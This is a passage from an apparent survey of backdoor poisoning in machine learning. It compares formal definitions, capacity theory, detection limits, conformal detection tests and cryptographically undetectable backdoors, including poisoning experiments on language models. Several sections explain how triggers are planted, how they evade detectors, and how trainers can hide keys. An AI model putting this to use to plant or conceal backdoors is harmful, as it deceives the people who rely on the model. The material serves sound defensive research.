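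Suppose the clean model's risk is 1/n. One attack gives a poisoned model whose risks are both 1,000/n, and another gives one whose risks are both 1/√n. The first attack is successful with C = 1,000, but the second fails because the ratio of its risks to the clean risk is √n, which grows without limit. Yet with 10,000 training examples, the risks are 0.1 under the first attack and 0.01 under the second. The first attack gives lower risks only above a million examples.

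The definition also needs the clean risk to approach zero. The paper measures risk by how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, so a good learner's risk can approach zero even when the labels are partly random. But if the model is too simple for the task, its risk may level off at, say, 0.05. Then, if no loss can exceed 1, every attack meets the definition with C = 20, even one that has no effect.

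Peinemann and colleagues instead set a threshold for how often the trigger must work. Their attacker adds one poisoned example with label y_p and supplies a function that adds the trigger to test inputs. The poisoned model must predict y_p on triggered inputs with probability at least 1 − δ, and must have "bounded statistical risk on clean data". With δ = 0.01, at least 99% of triggered inputs must get the attacker's label. The definition gives no numerical bound for the risk on clean data, although the paper proves risk bounds separately.

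### When a clean model counts as backdoored

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, point out a flaw in what they call the well-accepted definition. It says that a backdoored model f_b satisfies

f_b(A(x)) = t ≠ f_P(x)

where A puts the trigger on an input, t is the target class and f_P is a benign model. The definition puts no limit on what A does to the input. Suppose that A throws the input away and returns a picture of a zero, and that t = 0. A perfectly clean digit classifier answers 0 to every "triggered" input, so it counts as backdoored.

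The same trick works against several of the definitions above. An attacker who alters no training data meets Khaddaj and colleagues' imperceptibility condition exactly, and can meet the first version of their effectiveness condition by replacing test images with pictures of a zero. All three of Li and colleagues' risks are low, because an ordinary picture of a zero doesn't look malicious. Peinemann and colleagues' written definition lets the attacker choose any function as the trigger, so the trick satisfies it too, although the attack they construct works differently.

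Tang and colleagues repair the definition by adding a condition on the triggered input:

f_b(A(x)) = t, where f_P(x) ≠ t ≠ f_P(A(x))

The benign model must give the target label to neither the original input nor the triggered one. The backdoor region is the set of inputs x that meet the full condition. Outside it, the backdoored model must treat triggered inputs as the benign model does. If the attacker wants every class to become 0, the region contains all inputs except those that the benign model already labels 0 with or without the trigger. If the attacker wants only sevens to become 0, the region contains the sevens that the benign model doesn't label 0 when the trigger is added.

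The repair can greatly change an experiment's result. Suppose the trigger is a thick white ring around the digit, and the test set has 900 images from classes other than 0, all of which a clean classifier labels correctly. With the ring added, the clean classifier labels 600 of them as 0, and the backdoored one labels 890 as 0. The usual attack success rate is 890/900, or 98.9%. But the 600 images that the clean classifier gets wrong with the ring can't be in the backdoor region, so at most 300 images can show an effect of the poison.

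The repaired condition alone doesn't ensure that the model works normally without the trigger. A model that always answers 0 would meet it for a trigger that never changes the benign model's answer. Tang and colleagues deal with ordinary inputs separately. They define a "backdoor task" that differs from the normal task only on triggered inputs, and measure the distance between the two tasks.

The repair depends heavily on what f_P is. Tang and colleagues describe it as the benign model that outputs the true label, which would make it a perfect classifier. In the ring example, a perfect classifier would still recognise a seven inside the ring, so the 600 images would be back in the region. The clean classifier would then meet the backdoor condition on those images, and its ordinary weakness would count as a backdoor.

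Alternatively, f_P could be the model trained on the clean dataset. This excludes ordinary weaknesses from the backdoor region, but clean models trained with different seeds may classify ringed digits differently, since these are absent from that dataset. Whether an input is in the backdoor region could then depend on the seed.

### A backdoor as spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) starts from a perfect classifier, h*, which gives every input its true label. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and the learner chooses from a set H of rules that includes h*. Unless stated otherwise, the learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means picking a rule in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

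The attacker may only use triggers that leave the true label unchanged, so h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for essentially all clean inputs. This rules out replacing a seven with a zero. The attacker draws m examples from the class opposite to the target t, adds the trigger, labels them t and adds them to the clean data. The attack succeeds if some rule in H fits the clean and poisoned examples without any mistakes, and if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule ĥ satisfies

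Pr[ĥ(patch(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε_adv

for inputs x whose true label isn't t. This must hold however many clean examples the learner has. Low error on clean inputs follows once there are enough of them.

The attack can succeed only if H contains a rule that agrees with h* on clean inputs and gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. Manoj and Blum measure H's room for such rules by its "memorization capacity", the largest number k of disjoint sets of inputs to which rules in H can assign every combination of labels, one label per set, while still agreeing with h* on clean inputs with probability 1. For backdoors, each set must consist of the inputs produced by applying a permitted trigger to the non-target class.

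In a small example, every clean input is either (1, 0), with label +1, or (−1, 0), with label −1. Each rule in H outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the true rule outputs the sign of x₁. The trigger adds 1 to x₂, which turns (−1, 0) into (−1, 1), and the attacker wants this input labeled +1. The rule x₁ + 2x₂ gives 1 and −1 on the clean inputs, matching their labels, and −1 + 2 = 1 on the triggered input. The rule x₁ is also correct on the clean inputs but labels the triggered input −1. Rules that are correct on clean inputs can therefore give the set {(−1, 1)} either label, so the memorization capacity is at least 1.

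The spare capacity comes from x₂, which is always 0 in clean data. The corner that is always dark in Gu and colleagues' digit images provides spare capacity in the same way. Manoj and Blum show that if clean inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, linear rules have a capacity of at least d − s for triggers that add a fixed vector.

Their main theorems say that a successful attack exists if the capacity is at least 1 and cannot exist if it is 0. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, with k different triggers. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for one backdoor is of the order of

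(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε_adv

where VC(H), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that rules in H can label in every possible way. Memorization capacity is never larger than VC(H). The expression doesn't involve the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can be tiny if the clean dataset is large enough.

The number of poisoned examples in the theorem may be large. Linear rules with an intercept on images of 28 by 28 pixels have a VC dimension of 785. With δ = 0.05 and ε_adv = 0.01, the expression comes to about 78,800 poisoned images, before an unspecified constant. The theorem guarantees that an attack with that many examples works, but fewer may also be enough. Khan and Abusaqer's attacks on two linear classifiers needed no more than 400. For linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned example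 is enough with high probability if it is far enough from the origin. If the clean data have no component in the poisoned example's direction, the poisoned and clean linear models also agree on every clean input, which meets even *DeBackdoor*'s strict condition.

The attacker may not need to know which directions are spare. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the clean data, so moving along it hardly affects the true label. Suppose the data occupy s = 20 dimensions, every example is at least γ = 0.1 from the boundary between the classes, and δ = 0.05. Ignoring constants, Manoj and Blum's bound requires about 12,000 dimensions for a random trigger to work. Manoj's later thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), improves the bound, reducing this to about 2,300.

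Spare capacity can also exist when the clean data cover the whole space. If inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner's rules may change sign up to 10 times, but the true rule changes sign only 4 times, the other six changes are enough to mislabel three single points. Each point has probability zero, so the clean error doesn't change. But Manoj and Blum prove that linear rules through the origin have zero spare capacity if the clean distribution covers a whole convex region, except for the boundary between the classes, and if triggered inputs must stay inside that region.

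Much of this depends on H containing a perfect rule. If the clean dataset has labelling mistakes that no rule in H can fit, no rule can fit the combined dataset perfectly either, and every attack counts as a failure under the definition. The theory therefore probably doesn't cover Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression, which had a clean accuracy of 90.05%, even though the backdoor worked. The definition also excludes clean-label attacks, because it requires every poisoned example to have the wrong label.

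### One dataset, several verdicts

In the small example, any linear rule that makes no training mistakes on the poisoned dataset must assign +1 to (−1, 1), so the dataset is backdoored for a learner that only counts mistakes. Now suppose the learner must keep the length of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) at or below 1 and aims to give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Only the weights (1, 0) achieve this on the clean examples, and they give the poisoned example a score of −1. If most of the examples are clean, the learner keeps these weights and the trigger has no effect. Manoj and Blum prove more generally that when the trigger moves inputs by no more than the margin between the classes, such a learner cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned dataset, so a failure to fit the training data is a warning sign of poisoning.

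The clean model also depends on the learner. On clean data, x₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ both make no mistakes, so a learner that only counts mistakes might choose x₁ + 2x₂. That model would respond to the trigger without any attack.

The attack success rate also depends on the test inputs. The rule x₁ + 2x₂ gives the label +1 when the trigger adds 1 to x₂. If the test trigger adds only 0.4, the score is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 and the label is still −1. The same model therefore has an attack success rate of 100% with the first trigger and 0% with the second.

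Finally, suppose that x₂ varies slightly in the clean data, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The rule x₁ + 2x₂ now makes about 3 mistakes in 10 million clean inputs, and the trigger fails about as rarely. The chance that any of 10,000 clean training examples contradicts the rule is only 0.3%. By Khaddaj and colleagues' conditions, a poisoned dataset that leads to this rule is clearly backdoored. By Manoj and Blum's definition, however, the attack fails, because the memorization capacity is now zero and a learner with enough clean examples would see the mistakes.

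## Whether a backdoor can be recognised without further assumptions

A defender with only a suspect training set can't apply the definitions in the previous sections and has to look for signs of poisoning in the examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no such sign is reliable unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature that some of the images have.

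### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues' photographs of cats with pasted hats illustrate the problem, since real cats sometimes wear hats. Two training sets could contain exactly the same images and labels, even though cat owners took the hundred photographs with hats in one set and an attacker made them with an image generator in the other. A detector that uses only images and labels must classify both sets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. The pasted hats in the experiment look somewhat artificial, but Khaddaj and colleagues point out that more careful editing could remove that clue.

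An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet photographs answer "tennis ball". Adding antlers similarly makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues remark that most definitions would count the tennis ball as a backdoor attack. The edited-list definition doesn't, because nobody edited the list, and neither does Tang and colleagues' condition if the benign model also answers "tennis ball". But a defender has to know the dataset's history to apply the first, and needs a benign model to apply the second.

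Statisticians have long known how to find corrupted points in some kinds of data. If clean measurements follow a bell curve, for instance, a group of points far from the centre stands out. These methods depend on knowing how the clean data is distributed, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

### A detector that knows the clean distribution

The hats and tennis balls are only examples. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for a detector that knows far more than a real defender. The detector receives the training set and the exact distribution of clean examples, and must decide whether an attacker has replaced some of the training examples with draws from a second distribution. It doesn't know this second distribution, which must be almost entirely different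 from the clean one.

If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than a coin flip on at least one pair of distributions. If the number is finite, a detector can work for every pair only if the size of the training set is at least roughly the square root of the number of possible examples.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are pure noise, with every possible image equally likely. The attacker secretly picks a thousandth of all possible images at random and draws the poison from those. The two distributions are very different, but a sample from either looks like a collection of unrelated noise images. The only detectable difference is that poisoned images repeat sooner, and repeats become likely only when the sample size approaches the square root of the number of images to choose from. For images in CIFAR-10's format,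 Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector with a 10% error rate would need more than 10^3697 training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about ten examples.

Real photographs aren't noise, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific settings. Their definition doesn't require the poison to affect the trained model. In the noise example the poison would have no effect, because no learner could work out from a few thousand images which others the attacker had picked. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works for every attack, but a detector for every attack that does affect the model might still exist.

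In a second example from the same paper, the poisoning does change the model. Inputs of two classes cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the detector checks the data along one fixed direction. The attacker knows this direction, so they flip labels and move inputs without changing the distribution along it. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to flag the data, although the classifier's decision boundary had moved.

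### What defences assume

Many defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's latent space, the space of vectors that the network computes from images before choosing a class. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and discards examples with unusual vectors. An attacker who knows about this defence can make poisoned examples whose vectors resemble those of clean ones.

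Ordinary attacks can also defeat defences that look for poison in a network's activations. In one test by Khaddaj and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a dirty-label attack on 1.5% of the images reduced accuracy on triggered images to 19.9%. Activation clustering, which splits the activations into two groups and discards the smaller, left this accuracy at 19.7%. Spectral signatures, which looks for poison along the direction in which the activations vary most, raised it only to 31.0%.

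Other defences make assumptions about the trigger's size or shape. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger changes the image only slightly. A hat used as a trigger violates this assumption because it changes many pixels, but a person who sees it has no reason to be suspicious.

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, make an assumption about learning instead. They assume that training on poisoned data doesn't help the model with clean data, and that training on clean data doesn't help it with poisoned data. Let err(S | T) be the average error on S of a model trained on a random part, say half, of S and T together, and let err(S) be the error when there is no T. The set T is incompatible with S if

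err(S | T) ≥ err(S)

In the running example, learning that a white square means 0 doesn't help a model recognise ordinary sevens. Jin and colleagues prove that if every subset of the poison is incompatible with every subset of the clean data, and vice versa, then the smallest subset S with the lowest possible err(S) is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Removing such subsets one after another would separate the clean data from the poison.

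Finding these subsets exactly would take far too long, so the practical method approximates them. It trains on a random part of the data, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and repeats this, keeping fewer examples each time. It then trains a model on each resulting cluster, and each model votes on whether the other clusters are clean, with larger clusters having more votes.

Jin and colleagues tried the method in 165 attack scenarios on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In 134 of them, the trigger afterwards changed fewer than 1% of the model's answers from right to wrong. The method lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 93% to 91%. It did worst when the trigger was a small picture, such as a peace sign, succeeding in 12 of 24 such scenarios on CIFAR-10.

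The assumption is less secure for clean-label attacks, because a correctly labelled image of a cat in a hat may still help a model recognise other cats. Jin and colleagues saw a similar effect in one clean-label attack, where adding more poison raised accuracy on clean images of the poisoned class but lowered overall clean accuracy. Their method still stopped 41 of 45 clean-label attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues tested Jin and colleagues' method against eight attacks, and in seven it restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 82%. The exception was a clean-label attack, at a stated poisoning rate of 10%, that added the trigger without first making the images harder to classify. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 52% to only 71% in that attack, compared with 86% on clean images.

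The last common assumption is that a model can do well using only features that appear in many clean examples. One defence based on it splits the training set into many separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part, so a few of them can't overturn a large majority. This gives a certificate, but each model is trained on little data. In the earlier example, 80 of the 10,000 images are barred sevens. If a defender splits the images into 250 parts, about 73% of the models will have no barred seven in their training data. A defence that ignores any feature found in 100 or fewer images will ignore the white square, but also the barred sevens. According to Jin and colleagues, the best certificate of this kind at the time covered 16% of CIFAR-10 test images against 50 poisoned training images.

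The false-alarm rates of defences are also hard to judge from published results. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all papers test defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often the defences flag clean ones.

### A test for attacks that work

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* seems to contradict this. Esfandiari and colleagues argue that any effective poisoning attack is detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. They rely on the attack's success and assume nothing about the trigger's appearance.

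Their test uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single label. It starts with a non-conformity score, which measures how badly an input x with label y fits a dataset D. A simple choice is one minus the probability that a model trained on D gives to y. The score must not depend on the order of the examples in D. Ordinary training depends on order, so practical versions usually train the model once on separate data and keep it fixed.

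The score is then turned into a p-value by ranking. For a dataset of n examples,

p_D(x, y) = (number of examples with a score at least as high as that of (x, y)) / (n + 1)

where the count includes (x, y) itself. If D has 999 examples and 29 of them fit as badly as (x, y) or worse, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. The prediction set at threshold ε contains every label whose p-value is above ε. If the new example and those in D are exchangeable, this set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

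The conformal separability test compares the prediction sets from two datasets, one known to be clean and one suspect. Suppose the input is a seven with a white square, and the p-values are as follows.

| Label | p-value from clean data | p-value from suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Any other | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 |

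At ε = 0.1, the clean data give the set {7} and the suspect data give {0}. No label is in both sets, so the test flags the image. A program can run this test by flagging the input if the largest number in the last column, here 0.03, is at most ε.

Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack in the same terms. Let x′ be the triggered input, y its original label and y′ the attacker's label. The attack is (1 − r)-effective at this input if two conditions hold:

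- With the clean data, the p-value of y′ is below r and below the p-value of y.
- With the poisoned data, the p-value of y′ is above r, and that of every other label is at most r.

The attack in the table is 0.9-effective, with r = 0.1. At ε = r, the clean prediction set leaves out y′ and the poisoned set contains only y′, so the two sets can't overlap. Detection at that input therefore follows from the definition of effectiveness.

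It remains to show that an empty overlap is unusual when there is no attack. Each prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. If the two events are independent, both sets contain it with probability at least (1 − ε)², so the chance of an empty overlap is at most

1 − (1 − ε)²

which is 0.19 at ε = 0.1. This is a limit on false alarms, although Esfandiari and colleagues compare it with their rate of missed detections.

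### Results on images

In their experiments, Esfandiari and colleagues placed a 7×7 patch on 32×32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The table gives the attack success rate and the share of triggered test images that the test missed at ε = 0.1.

| Stated poisoning rate | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: missed | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 90.2% | 1.0% | 100% |
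| 0.002% | 69.0% | 47.8% | 1.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.2% | 87.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 100% | 1.4% |

As the theory predicts, the test misses fewer images when the attack is more successful. The false alarm rate on clean images never exceeded 1.6%. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the theoretical limit on false alarms to about 2%, but at a poisoning rate of 1% it raised the share of missed images on GTSRB from 1.4% to 14.3%.

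Even a low false-alarm rate matters when poison is rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%. If a defender screened 50,000 images, 50 of which had the trigger, a test with these error rates would flag about 49 of the 50 and about 400 clean images.

The stated poisoning rates are not comparable with those in most other papers because Esfandiari and colleagues chose new images to poison in every epoch, or pass through the data. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. A rate of 0.002% is one image out of 50,000 in each epoch, but up to 200 different images could carry the patch over the run. At 1%, about 43,000 of the 50,000 images would carry it at some point if the choices in each epoch are independent. The 69.0% success rate therefore doesn't show that an attacker could succeed by altering one image in a stored dataset.

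Oddly, the non-conformity score in these experiments can also be higher, meaning a worse fit, for the label that the model strongly favours. The score is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, divided by the part of the entropy that comes from the label being scored. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the printed formula gives scores of about 5.6 and 1.2. The conformal guarantee holds for any valid score, but a poor one can make the test less able to detect poison.

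Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, the targeted attack that changes the prediction for one unaltered image. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models at a poisoning rate of 1.1%, and the attack succeeded in 35% of cases. At ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of the successful attacks and had a false alarm rate of 3%. They report that this reduces the attack's success rate to 3.5%, though 9% of 35% is closer to 3.2%. The result is encouraging because neither the target image nor the small changes to the training images would look suspicious, but the 9% is a rough estimate because it is based on only about 35 successful attacks.

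### What the theorem requires

The limit of 0.19 depends on an independence assumption that is hard to satisfy. Esfandiari and colleagues require the pair of clean dataset and test example to be independent of the pair of suspect dataset and the same test example. But a random quantity is independent of itself only if it is constant, so two pairs that share a random test example can't be independent. The datasets also overlap. In the running example, they share 9,900 of their 10,000 images.

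A simpler argument avoids the problem. If the test example is exchangeable with each dataset, each prediction set misses the true label with probability at most ε, so the probability that at least one misses it is at most 2ε, however closely the datasets are related. At ε = 0.1, the limit on the probability of a false alarm is 0.20 instead of 0.19.

An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the suspect data is poisoned. An empty overlap is evidence that the test example isn't exchangeable with at least one of the datasets, but a seven with a white square isn't exchangeable with ordinary digits even if the suspect data is clean. In the first row of the table, where there was no poison, the test still flagged 9.8% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images because the clean data alone gave them no plausible label.

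The patch experiments used the training set before poisoning as the trusted clean dataset, which is the best possible reference. A defender would normally have to use other images, and differences unrelated to poisoning between those images and the training set could also cause empty overlaps.

Suppose the trusted photographs contain few hats, and a model trained on the suspect photographs classifies a dog in a hat as a cat. The test may flag the dog, but it would do the same if no one had tampered with the photographs and cat owners had started putting hats on their cats. It does not flag the tennis ball case, because models trained on either dataset give the same answer. The test finds inputs on which models trained on the two datasets disagree, and the defender has to decide whether an attacker caused the disagreement.

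The results of Khaddaj and colleagues and of Esfandiari and colleagues are largely compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who has one dataset and doesn't know what clean data should look like. The separability test doesn't help that defender. Esfandiari and colleagues add a trusted reference and assume that the attack works. Knowing what clean data looks like isn't enough, since Pichler and colleagues prove their impossibility result for a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly, and extend it to one that also receives the test input. The assumption that the attack works is therefore essential, and it holds only for a particular learner, score and threshold.

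### A trainer with a secret key

An attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier works normally, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

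The first construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker reverses the decision. A user who can only submit applications can't feasibly find one with a valid signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. However, a user who can read the classifier's parameters might notice the checker.

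The second construction hides the backdoor even from a user who has the parameters and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosines, whose answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

An honest trainer draws the g's and b's at random and learns only the weights w from the data. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that finding the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

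This attacker is stronger than a data poisoner because they can use the client's training set and the agreed algorithm unchanged, and tamper only with the random numbers. The dataset is clean by the edited-list definition, so comparing it with a trusted copy would show no difference, and retraining on it with untampered random numbers would give a model without this backdoor. A poisoner, by contrast, can influence the model only through the examples. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that poisoning can leave recognisable traces in the network's internal representations, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning attacks would probably not be undetectable in their sense.

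In the cosine construction, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better, so the key gives its holder no real advantage.

Their own construction applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with some restrictions on the later layers. The honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. The key lets its holder find two different inputs that produce almost the same output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can efficiently find pairs that come as close. The key doesn't let the trainer choose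 whatever label they like, so this backdoor is a different kind from the white square.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a poisoner can't hide a trigger rule in the same way. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and it enters training only through the labels of the examples. If the attack works, the trained model tells triggers from other inputs, so it has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction avoids this limit because the key enters training through the random numbers.

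Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when learning the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes that the poisoned training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the attack, so it doesn't cover poison optimised with a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and it concerns whether the defender can recover the rule, not whether they can discover that a backdoor exists.

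## Distances between the clean and backdoored data distributions

Pichler and colleagues' impossibility result applies when the poison's distribution is almost entirely different from the clean one. They measure the difference with total variation distance, which compares two distributions without training a model. The other common choice, Wasserstein-1 distance, also accounts for how far apart the examples are.

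### Total variation and Wasserstein-1

The total variation distance between two distributions μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(μ, ν) = maximum over events E of |μ(E) − ν(E)|

Suppose a pixel is either 0 or s, and it equals s with probability 0.1 in one dataset and 0.3 in another. The two probabilities differ by 0.2, so the total variation distance is 0.2, whatever s is.

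The Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 0.2 of the probability has to move a distance s, so W₁ = 0.2s. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an extreme case in which one distribution puts all its probability at 0 and the other puts all of it at s. Then TV = 1 for any s > 0, while W₁ = s, which shrinks towards zero as s does. Data with a faint trigger can therefore be as far from clean data in total variation as data with a bright one.

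Gibbs and Su also prove that

W₁ ≤ D × TV

where D is the diameter, the largest distance between any two points. Jacobs (2024), in *Drawing with Distance*, gives a version for discrete distributions in which only points with positive probability count towards D.

A small W₁ distance doesn't imply a small total variation distance. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density 1 + sin(2πnx), which has n narrow peaks on the interval from 0 to 1. As n grows, its W₁ distance from the uniform distribution falls as 1/(2πn), but the total variation distance stays at about 0.32.

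When the diameter is infinite, the total variation distance can be small even though W₁ is large. If 1/n of the probability moves from 0 to the point n, the total variation distance is 1/n, but W₁ is 1 for every n. In attacks like Peinemann and colleagues', a single poisoned example lies far from the origin, so it barely changes the total variation distance but can change W₁ considerably.

### Why the distance can't exceed the poisoning rate

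In the coin-toss definition, the learner's examples come from μ_poi = (1 − ρ)μ_cl + ρμ_bd. For any event E,

μ_poi(E) − μ_cl(E) = ρ(μ_bd(E) − μ_cl(E))

Taking the largest absolute value of each side gives

TV(μ_cl, μ_poi) = ρ × TV(μ_cl, μ_bd)

Total variation distance is at most 1, so the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is at most ρ. In the running example it is at most 0.01, whether the trigger works on every image or on none. Khan and Abusaqer's two attacks have the same distance, just as they have the same count of altered entries. The distance is 0.05 for both if clean digits never have wrong labels or white squares.

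The identity requires the untouched examples to follow μ_cl, which they don't if the attacker replaces images only from classes 1 to 9. The total variation distance is still at most ρ. Gibbs and Su note that this distance is the smallest probability that two draws, one from each distribution, differ when the draws may depend on each other in any way. An original example and the version the learner receives are such a pair, and they differ only if the attacker altered the example, which happens with probability ρ.

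W₁ is also proportional to the poisoning rate, but it depends on how much the trigger changes each image. If the white square covers 3×3 pixels that are always black in clean images, it moves each poisoned image a distance of √9 = 3. At a poisoning rate of 0.01, W₁ is therefore 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, ignoring labels. A grey square with a brightness of 0.1 would reduce W₁ to 0.003 without changing the total variation distance. Neither number predicts whether the attack will succeed, and Flynn and colleagues found that making the training trigger too strong weakens the attack.

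These distances are for one example, and small differences add up over a dataset. Pichler and colleagues consider a detector that knows both μ_cl and μ_bd and receives a clean or a poisoned dataset with equal probability. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

½ − ½ × (total variation distance between the two distributions of whole datasets)

If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the distance between clean and backdoored datasets of n examples is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 10,000 images, of which one is poisoned on average, the distance is 0.0001 per example but about 0.63 for the dataset. The best detector is wrong only 18% of the time, because the attacker's random selection sometimes picks no image. At ρ = 1%, its error rate is practically zero. However, using this detector requires knowing the trigger, which a real defender usually doesn't.

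### The backdoor distance

Tang and colleagues use a distance of this kind to compare what a benign model and a backdoored model learn. They describe each "task" as a joint distribution of inputs and labels. The primary task has the distribution μ_cl. The backdoor task includes both ordinary and triggered inputs, so its distribution corresponds to μ_poi, even though they call it the "backdoor distribution".

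To construct it, they start with μ_cl and give each triggered input β times the probability of the ordinary input it came from. They divide this probability among the labels in the proportions that the attacker wants, and leave all other inputs alone. The probabilities now add up to

Z = 1 − a + βb

where b is the probability of the backdoor region, the ordinary inputs on which the attacker wants the trigger to work, and a is the probability that their triggered versions have in clean data. Dividing everything by Z makes the total 1 again.

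The backdoor distance between the two tasks is

d = supremum over h of (E_cl[h] − E_poi[h])

where h can be any function that gives each labelled input a number from 0 to 1, and E_cl[h] and E_poi[h] are its averages under the two tasks. The supremum is the largest value of this difference, or the limit it approaches. The best h is 1 wherever the primary task gives more probability and 0 everywhere else. But then h simply marks an event, and the difference between its averages is the difference between that event's two probabilities. The backdoor distance is therefore the total variation distance. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which describes a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, restate the theory and call it total variation outright. Backdoor similarity is 1 − d.

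Tang and colleagues also state that d is never smaller than W₁. This is true if the diameter is at most 1, but they assume only that each number in the input lies between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such numbers, so an all-black image and an all-white one are √3,072, or about 55, apart. If one distribution contains only the black image and the other only the white one, d is 1 and W₁ is about 55. Dividing all distances by the diameter, with any distance between labels included, makes the statement true.

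The simplest case is a trigger that never occurs naturally. Then a = 0 and Z = 1 + βb, and triggered inputs have a total probability of βb/(1 + βb) in the backdoor task and zero in the primary task. The backdoor distance is

d = βb/(1 + βb)

With β = 0.1 and b = 0.9, this is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.083. Adding 900 triggered images to 10,000 clean ones gives the same value, 900/10,900. Tang and colleagues call β/(1 + β) the poisoning rate, which here would be about 0.091 and would match the first value only if b were 1.

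If triggered inputs do occur naturally, two more quantities matter. The ratio κ = b/a measures how much rarer they are in clean data than the ordinary inputs they came from. S is the total variation distance between the two tasks when both are restricted to triggered inputs. When κ is at least 1 and β lies between 1/κ and 1, Tang and colleagues prove that

(β/Z − (1 − S)/κ) × b ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × b

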